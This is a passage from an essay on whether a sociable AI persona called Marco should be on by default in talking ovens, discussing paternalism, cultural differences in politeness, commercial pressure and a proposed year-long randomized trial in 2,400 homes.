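The number of homes multiplies the harm and the good equally, so whether Marco does more harm than good depends on what happens in a single kitchen. A larger number of homes does justify spending more to find out. With 10 million ovens, a $5 million trial would cost 50 cents per oven. The number of homes also makes a default more important than any one owner's choice, since a maker can change how all those ovens behave in one night.

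### Paternalism, culture and commerce

Under a minimal-persona default, adults who want a friendly oven can still have one. About three-quarters of participants in the ten-country experiment wanted AI to be more humanlike, and Jayasiriwardene and colleagues found that some people even preferred a rougher manner, which seemed more authentic to them. The default leaves all these options open. The obvious objection is that adults can decide for themselves, but a maker who ships Marco switched on also chooses for the customer.

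A maker could reach people who never open the settings by asking once, when someone first plugs in the oven, whether they want it plain or chatty, with neither option preselected. Other people may use the oven too, so anyone in the kitchen should be able to switch it to plain by saying "plain, please."

Cultural difference is a better objection, because no manner is neutral everywhere. In German, an oven can't tell its owner to check the chicken without choosing between a formal and a familiar "you". A blunt confirmation that seems efficient in one country may seem rude in another. *HumT DumT* warns that its measure, which works on English, reflects Western norms. Freire and colleagues describe research by Spatola and colleagues in which belief in spirits and living objects affected how people interpreted robots, but differently for East Asian and Western participants.

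The rule can allow for cultural differences by letting local testers decide what counts as ordinary politeness. An oven sold in Japan could then use polite verb forms whose English equivalents would sound too formal in Ohio. Claims about feelings need no local adjustment, because an oven doesn't worry about its user, whatever language it speaks.

Commercial pressure could do the most damage. A company that earns money when people talk to its oven has a reason to make the plain version dull and to offer Marco every Sunday. The rule would have to forbid repeated offers and require that switching Marco off take no more steps than switching him on. Even then, companies would probably abandon a voluntary rule if a competitor sold an oven with a persona that charmed customers in the shop. Retailers or regulators could publish the results of the fifty-request test, as they do with energy ratings,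 so customers could see which ovens use the plain version by default.

Makers may also be overestimating what they would lose. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the appeal of a sociable manner fell by more than half in a month. If the same happens with household devices, much of Marco's advantage would be gone within a month.

### A trial in real kitchens

To settle the matter, researchers could put the same talking oven in 2,400 homes for a year and assign each home at random to one of four groups of 600:

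- The oven is plain, and nobody can change it.
- The oven starts plain, and people can turn Marco on.
- The oven starts as Marco, and people can turn him off.
- The oven is always Marco.

Comparing the two fixed versions would show the persona's effect, while comparing the two adjustable ones would show how much the default matters and how many people change it.

As in the simpler refrigerator trial described earlier, both versions would have to be equally accurate, and both would make planned errors on harmless subjects. Once a month, the oven might say that the shiny side of the foil has to face the food. The researchers would record how often people accepted these errors and correct advice. With 600 homes per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points in how often people accepted errors, even if households varied widely in how much they checked the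 advice.

The oven would also log how long each task took, how often people had to repeat themselves and whether they finished. Software on the oven could count personal remarks without sending them anywhere. *Tailored to you* (2026), a multi-day study of personalized AI, asked people whether they regretted what they had told the chatbot. It would be useful to ask this too, because regret separates overdisclosure from conversation that people were happy to have.

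In the tenth month, every oven would offer its owner a $20 cleaning kit. In half of the homes using Marco, the character would make the offer, and in the other half a neutral voice would make it in the same words. This would test whether a familiar character sells more than a plain voice, which none of the persuasion experiments tested. All participants would have agreed beforehand to receive some false information and some offers, and could return the kit for a full refund.

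A year is long enough for the novelty to wear off and for guests, illnesses and holidays to occur. At least a third of the homes should include someone who is over 75 or has a disability that affects how they cook, because an average across all homes could hide a large loss for them. Children would need a separate study, since New York's list bars much of Marco's manner for minors.

The researchers should publish in advance which results would count against each side. If people with the plain oven finished as many tasks as people with the Marco persona, accepted fewer errors and had fewer regrets, makers would have little excuse for shipping ovens with Marco switched on. If they accepted just as many errors, gave up on more recipes and liked cooking less, Marco should be on by default.
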